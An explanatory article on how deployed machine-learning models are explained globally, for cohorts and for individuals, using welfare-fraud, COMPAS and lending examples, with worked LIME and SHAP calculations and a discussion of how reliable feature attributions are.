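# Global, local and cohort explanations of deployed models, and the reliability of post-hoc feature attributions

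## What it means to explain a deployed model

A trained machine learning model is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. A bank's credit model might take an applicant's income, debts, missed payments and length of credit history, and return an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that the applicant will default. The bank picks a threshold and refuses everyone whose score is above it. A model is deployed when an organisation uses its scores to make decisions about real people. Explaining the model means describing, in terms a person can follow, how the features lead to the scores. The explanation may cover everyone the model scores, a subgroup such as recent immigrants, or one applicant.

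The model is a function *f* that turns an applicant's features *x* into a score *f(x)*, and the decision rule is "refuse if *f(x)* is greater than *t*". The score and the threshold need separate explanations, as two Dutch welfare-fraud models show. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam ranked all its welfare recipients by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, so whether a given score led to an investigation depended on everyone else's scores. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, from the same newsroom, describes a model with a fixed threshold, where applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

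The Rotterdam case suggests that a model can still need explaining after its code is public. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports had the source code, the trained model file and the training data. The model passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine yes-or-no questions, and combined the 500 results into one score. Although anyone can read a single tree, nobody can tell from reading all 500 how being a woman affects a score. The reporters therefore made two copies of the training data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both. Being recorded as a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02. The average scores of the actual women and men in the data differed by only 0.01, because other inputs correlated with gender partly offset the effect. The same technique showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2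 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The reporters acknowledge a weakness in the technique, since changing one fact at a time creates some improbable people, such as a person over 60 with a young child, whom the model may never have to score in practice.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

The reporters produced a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that comes from a separate procedure applied after training. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a points table. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues call such models intrinsically interpretable in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020).

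*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin says a model may be a "black box" either because it is too complicated for a person to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation of either kind of black box cannot match the model everywhere, because it would then be the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanations agree with the model in 90 percent of cases, they are wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person who receives one cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. The organisation also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

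Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences; otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. However, COMPAS is a somewhat weak point of comparison, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that simple rules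 can match a secret score, but not that they can match the best complex model.

Rudin bases that larger claim on experience with structured data, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well, and more recently on a theoretical argument. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) starts from the observation that, for many data sets, many different models have nearly the same error. Noise causes this, because when outcomes are partly random, no model can predict them closely, and a large set of models ends up near the best achievable score. If that set is large enough, and if simple functions can approximate complicated ones reasonably well, some of the models in it will be simple. Rudin concedes that the argument does not carry over to images and language, where the input nearly always determines the right answer and very complex networks dominate.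 Loan default looks like the noisy kind of problem, since one of two people with identical files may default while the other repays.

The evidence since then is mixed. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reply directly to Rudin and report results that "lean the other way". They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Complex models averaged 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. A predictor built only from the post-hoc explanations of SHAP, a widely used attribution method, reached 0.895. They interpret this to mean that an organisation can keep the complex model's accuracy and lose little of what the readable one would have shown.

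Selbæk and Hammer's own analysis raises a difficulty for this reading. They attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which additive explanations like these cannot convey. The explanation therefore covers roughly what the readable alternative would have offered anyway and leaves out the part that gives the model its extra accuracy. The results are also not direct evidence about lending, because the study dropped a credit data set in which most columns were yes-or-no variables. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the dispute also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their measure does not cover.

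Other work suggests that the amount of performance lost by using a readable model varies from case to case. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models did better by a limited margin, and a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off but also no inherent advantage in explainability for readable models. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donor kidneys, readable rules added almost no error on organs with dual certification. Most of the added error fell on organs with single certification, which were also hard for the complex model. A lender that looked only at the average gap could miss that the added error was concentrated in one group. *Transparent AI* (2025) lists loan approval among the decisions where some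 loss of performance may be worth accepting. All of these findings are consistent with the least demanding of Rudin's policy proposals, that an organisation introducing a black box should have to report how well a readable model does on the same task.

A readable model can still be unfair or inaccurate. Amsterdam chose a readable type of model, gave it only 15 features, and left out gender and ethnicity. Even so, Lighthouse Reports found that the first version was 30 percent more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship. The city reweighted the training data and ran a live pilot in the summer of 2023. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city shelved the model that November. Staff could see which features entered each score, but they had to count wrong flags by group to find the bias.

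### Global, cohort and local questions

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a model *f* on some region of inputs as a second, simpler model that stays close to *f* throughout that region. The explanation is global if the region contains every input on which people are meant to use *f*, and local if it contains only the inputs within a distance *r* of one particular case. A local explanation therefore depends on *r*, which somebody has to choose. A cohort explanation takes a subgroup as its region, although Stiglic and colleagues point out that it can also be classed as global, because the subgroup is a small population, or as local, because it is a collection of single cases.

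In lending, a global explanation describes what drives a model's scores overall. For example, missed payments might matter most and debts second. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, caution that a full global account of a complex model is hard to reach and that methods commonly explain it in parts instead.

The cohort question is what drives the scores of a particular group, such as recent immigrants, and it can have a different answer. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) examined about 300,000 US credit records and found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied, apparently because their short credit files resembled those of young people, who repay less well on average. A ranking of features for the whole population would not have revealed this. *Immigration and Credit in America*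 (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) reports that immigrants' average score at age thirty is 20 points higher than that of non-immigrants, although their credit card limits stay lower for a decade after arrival. The two results are compatible because the 2007 report compared scores with later repayment, while the 2025 paper compared the scores of two groups.

Most people would ask the local question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) phrases it as "Why did my loan get rejected?" and notes that answers to it do not add up to an understanding of the whole system.

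Different people ask these questions for different purposes. Developers mostly want global and cohort answers, because they are looking for faults. Rudin recounts how the builders of a medical network noticed that it was picking up the word "portable" in x-ray images, which reflected the equipment and not the patient's health. Auditors look for unequal treatment of groups, often from outside. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes audits in which researchers feed a system new inputs and study the outputs without knowing its design. Regulators ask whether a firm understands and can answer for the model it runs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which covers financial supervision, treats explainability as essential to accountability, legal compliance and consumer trust.

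Human reviewers need local explanations because they handle cases one at a time. According to the City of Amsterdam, its model showed the caseworker which data had led to the label "investigation-worthy". The affected person also needs a local explanation, but uses it to understand the decision, do better next time, or challenge it. In some places, the law gives people a right to an explanation so that they can challenge a decision.

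### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call an explanation reliable may mean that it is stable, faithful, or useful for some task. An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method or barely changes the input. Many methods probe the model with a random sample of inputs, and Carrillo and colleagues note that the explanation varies with the sample, so rerunning the method can change the explanation.

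An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. In a weak sense, this means that it reproduces the model's outputs, which Selbæk and Hammer test by rebuilding predictions from explanations. In a stronger sense, it must also identify the features the model uses. How convincing an explanation looks is a poor guide to its faithfulness in either sense. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether common quality measures could detect the damage. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features ranked the intact version above the damaged one only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance.

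An explanation's usefulness depends on the task, so the task has to be stated. An explanation spread over forty features may be faithful but still useless to a practitioner, as Selbæk and Hammer observe. Mohseni and colleagues list trust, task performance and the accuracy of a user's mental model among the things researchers measure. A method can do well on trust and badly on the other two. For example, people may come to trust a system whose workings they have misunderstood.

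An explanation can be stable and wrong. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income, and does not use the applicant's address. Of 1,000 past applicants, it refused 500, of whom 475 live in the harbour district, and accepted 500, of whom 475 live elsewhere. An explanation method searches for the single feature that best predicts the refusals. It picks the address, which predicts them better than income or repayments alone because the model uses the ratio of the two. If a harbour resident who earns 3,000 euros a month and repays 1,500 is refused, the method therefore gives the address as the reason. It gives the same reason if it is run a hundred times on the same records, or if the applicant's income changes by one euro. The explanation also agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 decisions. But it is wrong, because a different address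 on the form would not change the model's score.

The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores that COMPAS gives defendants, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the fitted model tracked the scores without describing how COMPAS computes them. Rudin would call approximations of this kind "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. That finding does not depend on the fitted model, because it comes from comparing scores with what defendants later did.

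## How LIME and SHAP explain one refused loan

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a model's output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing such numbers, and a small invented lender is enough to follow both by hand. The lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: high income (I), long credit history (H) and high debt (D), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its model computes

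score = 40 + 20I + 20H − 10D − 20D(1 − I)

and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. A high score is therefore good, unlike in a model that predicts default.

The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. High debt costs 10 points for a person with high income and 30 points for a person without it. For the same reason, high income is worth 20 points to a person with low debt and 40 points to a person with high debt. The applicant has low income, a long credit history and high debt, so the score is 40 + 20 − 10 − 20 = 30, and the lender refuses the loan. Only eight different applicants are possible:

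| High income | Long history | High debt | Score | Decision | Answers that differ from the applicant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 30 | Refused | 0 (the applicant) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 | Approved | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 10 | Refused | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 60 | Approved | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50 | Approved | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 80 | Approved | 2 |
| No | No | No | 40 | Refused | 2 |
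| Yes | No | No | 60 | Approved | 3 |

### LIME: a linear model fitted near the applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The method rests on the idea that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may be close to linear around one case. LIME generates many altered versions of the case, obtains the model's score for each, gives more weight to the versions that resemble the original, and fits a simple model to the weighted scores. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. LIME only has to submit inputs and read outputs, so it works on any model.

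In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, the sum runs over the altered cases z, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for example by capping the number of features. The weight π(z) is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between z and the applicant, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

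With only eight possible applicants, LIME can use all of them instead of a sample. Suppose first that all eight get equal weight. High income adds 20 points for the four people with low debt and 40 for the four with high debt, so its coefficient is the average, +30. High debt costs 30 points without high income and 10 with it, which averages to −20. A long history always adds 20. The fitted model is

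g = 35 + 30I + 20H − 20D

which gives the applicant 35 points instead of 30. In fact it misses all eight scores by exactly 5 points, because a linear formula has no place for the interaction. By the usual measure the fit is still good, as it accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the scores. But it gives 45 points to a person with high income, a short history and high debt, whom the lender's model scores at 50 and approves.

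Now suppose each changed answer halves the weight, so the applicant counts 1, people who differ in one answer count 1/2, and so on down to 1/8. People with high debt then have two-thirds of the total weight, so the coefficient for high income moves towards its effect among them, becoming 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 20 = +33.3. People with low income also have two-thirds, so the coefficient for high debt becomes −(2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 10) = −23.3. The fitted score for the applicant is now 32.2, which is closer to the true 30.

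If each change multiplies the weight by w, the coefficients are 20 + 20/(1 + w) for high income and −30 + 20w/(1 + w) for high debt. As w approaches zero, they approach +40 and −30, which are the changes in score from altering only one answer. High income would raise the applicant's score from 30 to 70, and low debt would raise it from 30 to 60.

All three pairs of coefficients are correct for their own definition of "near", but the definition can affect what the applicant is told. Debt and credit history tie for second place behind income under equal weights, but debt alone comes second under any narrower weighting. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's users choose the weights by rule of thumb.

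Real models have too many possible inputs to list, so LIME draws a random sample, and its coefficients can vary from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. They also used LIME to show that a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group.

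Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model bends sharply even close to the case, and they suggest showing the user how well the linear model fits. Patel (2026) found a limit to this check in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. When Patel grouped people's ages into bands before passing them to a fixed income model, LIME's fit stayed almost constant even where its coefficients changed. In Patel's set-up, a LIME coefficient is a slope, the change in output for a one-standard-deviation change in the feature, so the coefficients do not add up to the prediction.

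### SHAP: dividing the gap between two scores

SHAP divides a specific total among the features, namely the gap between the applicant's score and a comparison score. The rule for dividing it comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to share a team's earnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time and credit each with the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. The amount may depend on who is already there, so average it over every possible order of joining. For a team N of n members, the Shapley value of member i is

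φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, |S| is the size of the group, and the value function v gives the earnings of any group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

When the rule is applied to a loan, the features are the members, and v(S) is the model's score given only the applicant's features in S. But the lender's model cannot score a form with blanks. One solution is to fill the blanks with the answers of a single reference person. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this approach Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

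Take as reference a person with high income, a long history and low debt, who scores 80. The applicant's credit history is the same, so filling it in never changes the score and its Shapley value is 0. That leaves two orders for the other features:

| Order | Steps | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 80 → 60 → 30 | −20 | −30 |
| Debt, then income | 80 → 70 → 30 | −40 | −10 |
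| Average | | −30 | −20 |

The values sum to −50, the gap between 30 and 80. The full formula gives the same answer. For three features, its weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Income's four contributions are −20 (nothing else known), −20 (history known), −40 (debt known) and −40 (both known), so income's value is −6.7 − 3.3 − 6.7 − 13.3 = −30.

LIME's +30 for income estimates how much a high income would raise the score for inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP's −30 is how much the applicant's score drops because they lack the reference person's high income.

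If the reference is instead a person with low income, a long history and low debt, who scores 60, only debt differs. Debt therefore receives −30, the whole gap between the applicant's 30 and the reference's 60. Income receives 0 because the two people have the same income, even though a higher income would have got the applicant the loan.

### Background data

SHAP usually fills the blanks from a set of reference examples, called background data, and averages the resulting scores. With both reference people as background, an empty form scores (80 + 60)/2 = 70. Knowing only the applicant's low income gives 60, because both completed forms are identical. Knowing only the high debt gives (70 + 30)/2 = 50, and knowing both gives 30. Income therefore contributes −10 if it comes first and −20 if it comes second, an average of −15. Debt contributes −20 if it comes first and −30 if it comes second,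 an average of −25. The two averages sum to −40, the difference between the applicant's score of 30 and the empty form's 70.

These values are also the averages of those from the two separate comparisons, which were −30 and 0 for income and −20 and −30 for debt. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proved in 2021 that this holds for any model and any number of background examples, so a user can read a SHAP value as the average of many one-to-one comparisons.

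Changing the background changed the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant stayed the same. The main reason is income when the applicant is compared with the person who scores 80, but debt when the applicant is compared with both people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the background as part of what SHAP estimates. A larger sample can bring the values closer to those for a given population, but it cannot determine whether the lender should compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones.

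Hwang and colleagues report that SHAP's official tutorials commonly use 100 background examples. Some users save time by averaging the background into a few cases, but these may not match any real person. Patel used 40 real records instead, because averaging numeric occupation codes would have produced a code that matches no occupation.

SHAP and LIME also compare a prediction with different averages. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts the chance that a driver will crash. SHAP explains the difference between the driver's predicted risk and the average for all drivers, whereas LIME explains the difference from the average for similar drivers.

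### Completeness and linearity

The checks on the sums worked because SHAP is complete. An attribution method is complete if the values for all features always add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the background. Some papers call this property efficiency or local accuracy. LIME lacks it, as shown by its fitted score of 35 for an applicant whom the model scored 30.

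SHAP is also linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines linearity for models that add up one function per feature. Each feature must receive the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. Sundararajan and Najmi use a broader definition, in which a feature's attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each model.

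The loan model's score is the sum of an additive part, 40 + 20I + 20H − 10D, and an interaction part, −20D(1 − I). When the applicant is compared with the person who scores 80, the additive part contributes −20 for income and −10 for debt. The interaction part falls from 0 to −20 only when low income and high debt are both present, so the Shapley rule assigns −10 to each feature. The totals are again −30 for income and −20 for debt. The applicant sees only these totals and cannot tell that 20 of the 50 points lost came from the combination.

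Shapley values are the only way to divide the total that satisfies completeness, linearity and two further conditions. These are symmetry, which gives equal values to features that contribute equally to every group, and the dummy condition, which gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. Lundberg and Lee prove a similar uniqueness result from slightly different conditions and present it as a reason to prefer SHAP. However, the proof takes the value function as given. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers fill in missing features in many ways, get very different values, and can cite the same theorem for all of them. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and similarly conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so anyone who publishes attributions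 should state the assumptions behind them.

### From three features to hundreds

Each feature is either known or blank, so n features make 2ⁿ groups. Three features make 8 groups, ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. With 100 background examples, an exact explanation for twenty features requires the model to score over 100 million forms. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact explanations at about ten features.

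Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with the original method, gets around the limit by turning the Shapley formula into a regression. It treats each group S as a data point, with v(S) as the outcome and a yes-or-no variable for each feature in the group. A weighted linear regression on all the groups returns the exact Shapley values if the weight of a group is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

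where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The empty and full groups get infinite weight, which forces the values to add up to the right total. In the loan example the other six groups all get a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns −30, 0 and −20 against the person who scores 80. The procedure resembles LIME, but the weights do not favour cases close to the applicant. They favour very small and very large groups, in which a single feature's effect is easiest to isolate. With ten features, a group of one counts 70 times as much as a group of five.

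Most groups carry little weight, so Kernel SHAP draws a random sample of groups in proportion to their weights. It completes each sampled form from the background data, averages the scores and runs the regression. For a model with 12 features, Patel sampled 1,500 groups and completed each with 40 background records. Each explanation required scoring about 60,000 forms and took roughly 2.5 seconds. This time adds up over a whole portfolio. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases from a credit data set once. Because both the groups and the background examples may be drawn at random, a second run can rank different features at the top.

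Tree SHAP explains models built from decision trees without sampling groups of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works. Because a tree sorts all possible inputs into a limited number of leaves, an algorithm can track every group at once as it moves down the branches. Its running time grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. Direct calculation takes time proportional to TLM2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had 315 inputs, so direct calculation over 2³¹⁵ groups is infeasible, but its 500 trees were at most nine questions deep, which keeps D small. For a medical data set with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would need almost two days of processor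 time for basic explanations.

"Exact" here means free of sampling error for a given way of filling the blanks. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that exact values can be computed efficiently when the trees' outputs add up to a numeric score, but that the problem is NP-hard when the trees vote and the majority decides. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper also finds the problem hard for common kinds of neural network, even with a single reference person.

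### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

So far, the blanks have come from the background data regardless of the known features. If the applicant's low income was known, the missing debt could still come from a background person with high income. This is independent filling, also called marginal or interventional filling. Blanks on the same form all come from the same background person, so the method ignores only the dependence between known and missing features. Conditional filling instead takes the missing debt only from people whose known features match the applicant's, in this case people with low income. The two methods give the same result if the features are statistically independent, but features in credit data rarely are.

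Suppose the background is 100 past applicants, all with a long credit history. Fifty have high income and low debt and score 80, and fifty have low income and high debt and score 30. The average is 55, so the attributions for an applicant who scores 30 must sum to −25. Under independent filling, low income alone gives (60 + 30)/2 = 45 and high debt alone gives (70 + 30)/2 = 50. Averaging over the two orders gives income −15 and debt −10. Under conditional filling, low income alone and high debt alone each give 30, because the two always occur together in the records. The first feature added therefore accounts for the whole −25, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature −12.5.

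The difference grows if the form includes a field the model doesn't use. Suppose the form also records whether an applicant lives in the harbour district, and that all the low-income applicants in the records live there and none of the others do. Independent filling gives the address 0 and doesn't change the other values. Conditional filling gives income, debt and address −8.3 each, so it attributes a third of the shortfall to a field the model doesn't use.

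Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard this as a decisive flaw. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Typing a different income into the form doesn't change the debt field, even if income and debt are linked in the world. The entries cause the score, so finding out which ones were responsible means setting some by hand and letting the others vary as they normally would. This method, independent filling, requires no theory of how income affects debt. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent filling.

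Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional filling can mislead audits. A firm might remove a sensitive feature from its model, run SHAP with conditional filling, and wrongly conclude that the model still uses the feature. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional filling gave the other seven non-zero values. The dummy condition does not prevent this because it applies to the value function, which under conditional filling depends on features the model does not use.

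The case for conditional filling is that independent filling can create unrealistic applicants. In the example of 100 past applicants, it produced people with low income and low debt, and people with high income and high debt, although the records contain neither. The lender's formula gives sensible scores for such people, but a model trained on those records could return anything. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance and that explanations based on it can mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

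Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this goes wrong. They generated data with 20 features that normally moved together, created outliers by making the first five disagree with the rest, and trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should have given those five features the five largest values. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional filling failed far less often. The task is especially hard for independent filling because mixing features from different records breaks the correlations the model was trained to check. The error rates may be lower for a model that predicts default.

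In another experiment, more relevant to lending, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two models made the same prediction in 98.5 percent of cases. Independent filling gave sex an attribution of zero in the adjusted model, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for both models. Zero is defensible because the adjusted model barely responds to the entry for sex, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether decisions still follow sex through other features. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, left out gender but still wrongly flagged women more often.

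Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both methods are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. Independent filling is true to the model because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional filling is true to the data because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. They use a bank explaining a refusal as an example of when to be true to the model. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each method, and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from independent filling. This result was close to guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they measured. In a linear model, a feature's independent Shapley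 value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly the amount that resetting the feature removes.

Chen and colleagues take their example of explaining the data from cancer research, where scientists care about the genes rather than a particular model. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent filling did. When they fitted a different type of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, independent filling also respected the correlations better. The choice of model can therefore settle part of the disagreement.

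Conditional filling also requires an estimate of what the absent features look like given the known ones. Using only exact matches in the records soon fails. If every value on the applicant's form is unique, as an income recorded to the euro may be, the only match is the applicant, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then receive equal values whatever the model does. Aas and colleagues instead fitted statistical distributions to the data, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models already trained on many tables. The explanation then depends on a second model, which may have errors. Marzouk and colleagues prove that conditional values are NP-hard to compute exactly for a single decision tree with an ordinary data set as background, although independent values for the same tree are easy to compute.

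Recent papers have not settled whether conditional or independent filling is better. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours conditional filling, arguing that the alternative emphasises a model's algebra too much and its statistical behaviour too little, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard. Yet Marzouk and colleagues note that the popular programs, Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, typically compute the independent version. Tree SHAP also has a setting that falls between the two, which estimates absent features from how the training data split at each branch. Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed independent filling, with extra credit for features near the top of the trees.

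Independent filling is the better choice if the lender wants to explain which entries on the form lowered the refused applicant's score, because it attributes none of the reduction to an address that the model ignores. The lender should then check that the score does not depend on combinations of answers the model has never seen. The applicant cannot make that check, and cannot tell which kind of filling the lender used, since both sets of values add up to −25.

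## One lending model explained for everyone, for a cohort and for one person

In the invented lender's model, high debt lowers the score by 10 points for a person with high income and by 30 points for a person with low income. If half the population has each income level, the average reduction is 20 points, which is not the reduction for any individual. Relying on the average can also lead to a wrong prediction of the lender's decision. A person with high income, a short credit history and low debt scores 60. With high debt, subtracting the average would give 40, a refusal, but the model would give 50, an approval. The lender approves everyone with high income, whatever their debt. Debt decides the outcome only for people with low income and a long credit history, such as the refused applicant.

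Explaining the model separately for each income group recovers the true deductions of 10 and 30 points. The split is obvious here because the formula is short enough to read. With a real model, a lender usually starts from a global explanation and has to work out whether it hides groups like these.

### Three global measures

Suppose the eight possible applicants are equally common, so that the average score is 50. Three widely used global tools then give these results:

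| Feature | Partial dependence (change in average score) | Permutation importance (average squared error) | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +30 | 500 | 15 |
| Long history | +20 | 200 | 10 |
| High debt | −20 | 250 | 10 |

Partial dependence is the average score when everyone is given the same value for one feature. Setting debt to "high" on every form gives an average of 40, and setting it to "low" gives 60. The reporters did the same calculation when they set everyone in the Rotterdam welfare data to "man" and then to "woman". Their result of almost 0.02 is also an average, so the effect could have been much larger for some people than for others.

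For a feature with many values, such as income in euros, repeating the calculation at each value gives a partial dependence curve. This curve is the average of the curves calculated in the same way for each person. Averaging can hide differences between cases, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and on other days, but the global curve blends the two patterns. Plotting the individual curves shows that people or cases differ, but not which feature accounts for the difference.

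Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become when one column of the data is shuffled among the applicants. Analysts normally compare the predictions with real outcomes, but the table treats the model's original scores as correct. Shuffling changes the debt entry for half the applicants, which moves the score by 30 points for those with low income and 10 points for those with high income. Squaring the errors gives the 30-point changes extra weight, so debt ranks above credit history, although the two tie on average absolute SHAP value. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, object that shuffling can create impossible people, such as someone who graduated before being born. Partial dependence has the same weakness when features are correlated.

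The third measure averages SHAP values over all applicants, ignoring their signs so that positive and negative values don't cancel. With the whole population as background data, debt's SHAP value is −12.5 for low-income applicants with high debt and +12.5 for those with low debt. For high-income applicants, the values are −7.5 and +7.5. The average size is 10, the same as for credit history, so the two features tie in the global ranking. This tie is another result of averaging that describes neither group, because debt matters more than credit history for low-income applicants and less for high-income applicants.

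### What other summaries of SHAP values reveal

By default, the SHAP software ranks features globally by their average absolute SHAP values. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on rankings of this kind somewhere in their work. The researchers then compared the default with three other summaries of the same SHAP values. The first is the range, which is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. The second is the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5 percent. The third is how often a feature is among the three most important for an individual.

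For a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, the ranking of features depended on how their importance was summarized. Capital gains ranked third by average importance, the default measure, but were among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34 percent. Capital losses ranked eighth by average and second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. A developer who read only the default ranking could conclude that capital gains matter to most people's predictions and that capital losses hardly matter to anyone's.

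Seven of the ten developers took part in a second study that showed them the default ranking first and then all four. They became less sure they understood the model. Five of them treated disagreement between rankings as something to investigate, and one, working with health data, noticed patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20. Some doubted they would have time for such comparisons in their ordinary work. Since everyone saw the default first, the study cannot separate the effect of seeing more rankings from the effect of spending longer looking at the model. But the differences between the rankings do not depend on the interviews.

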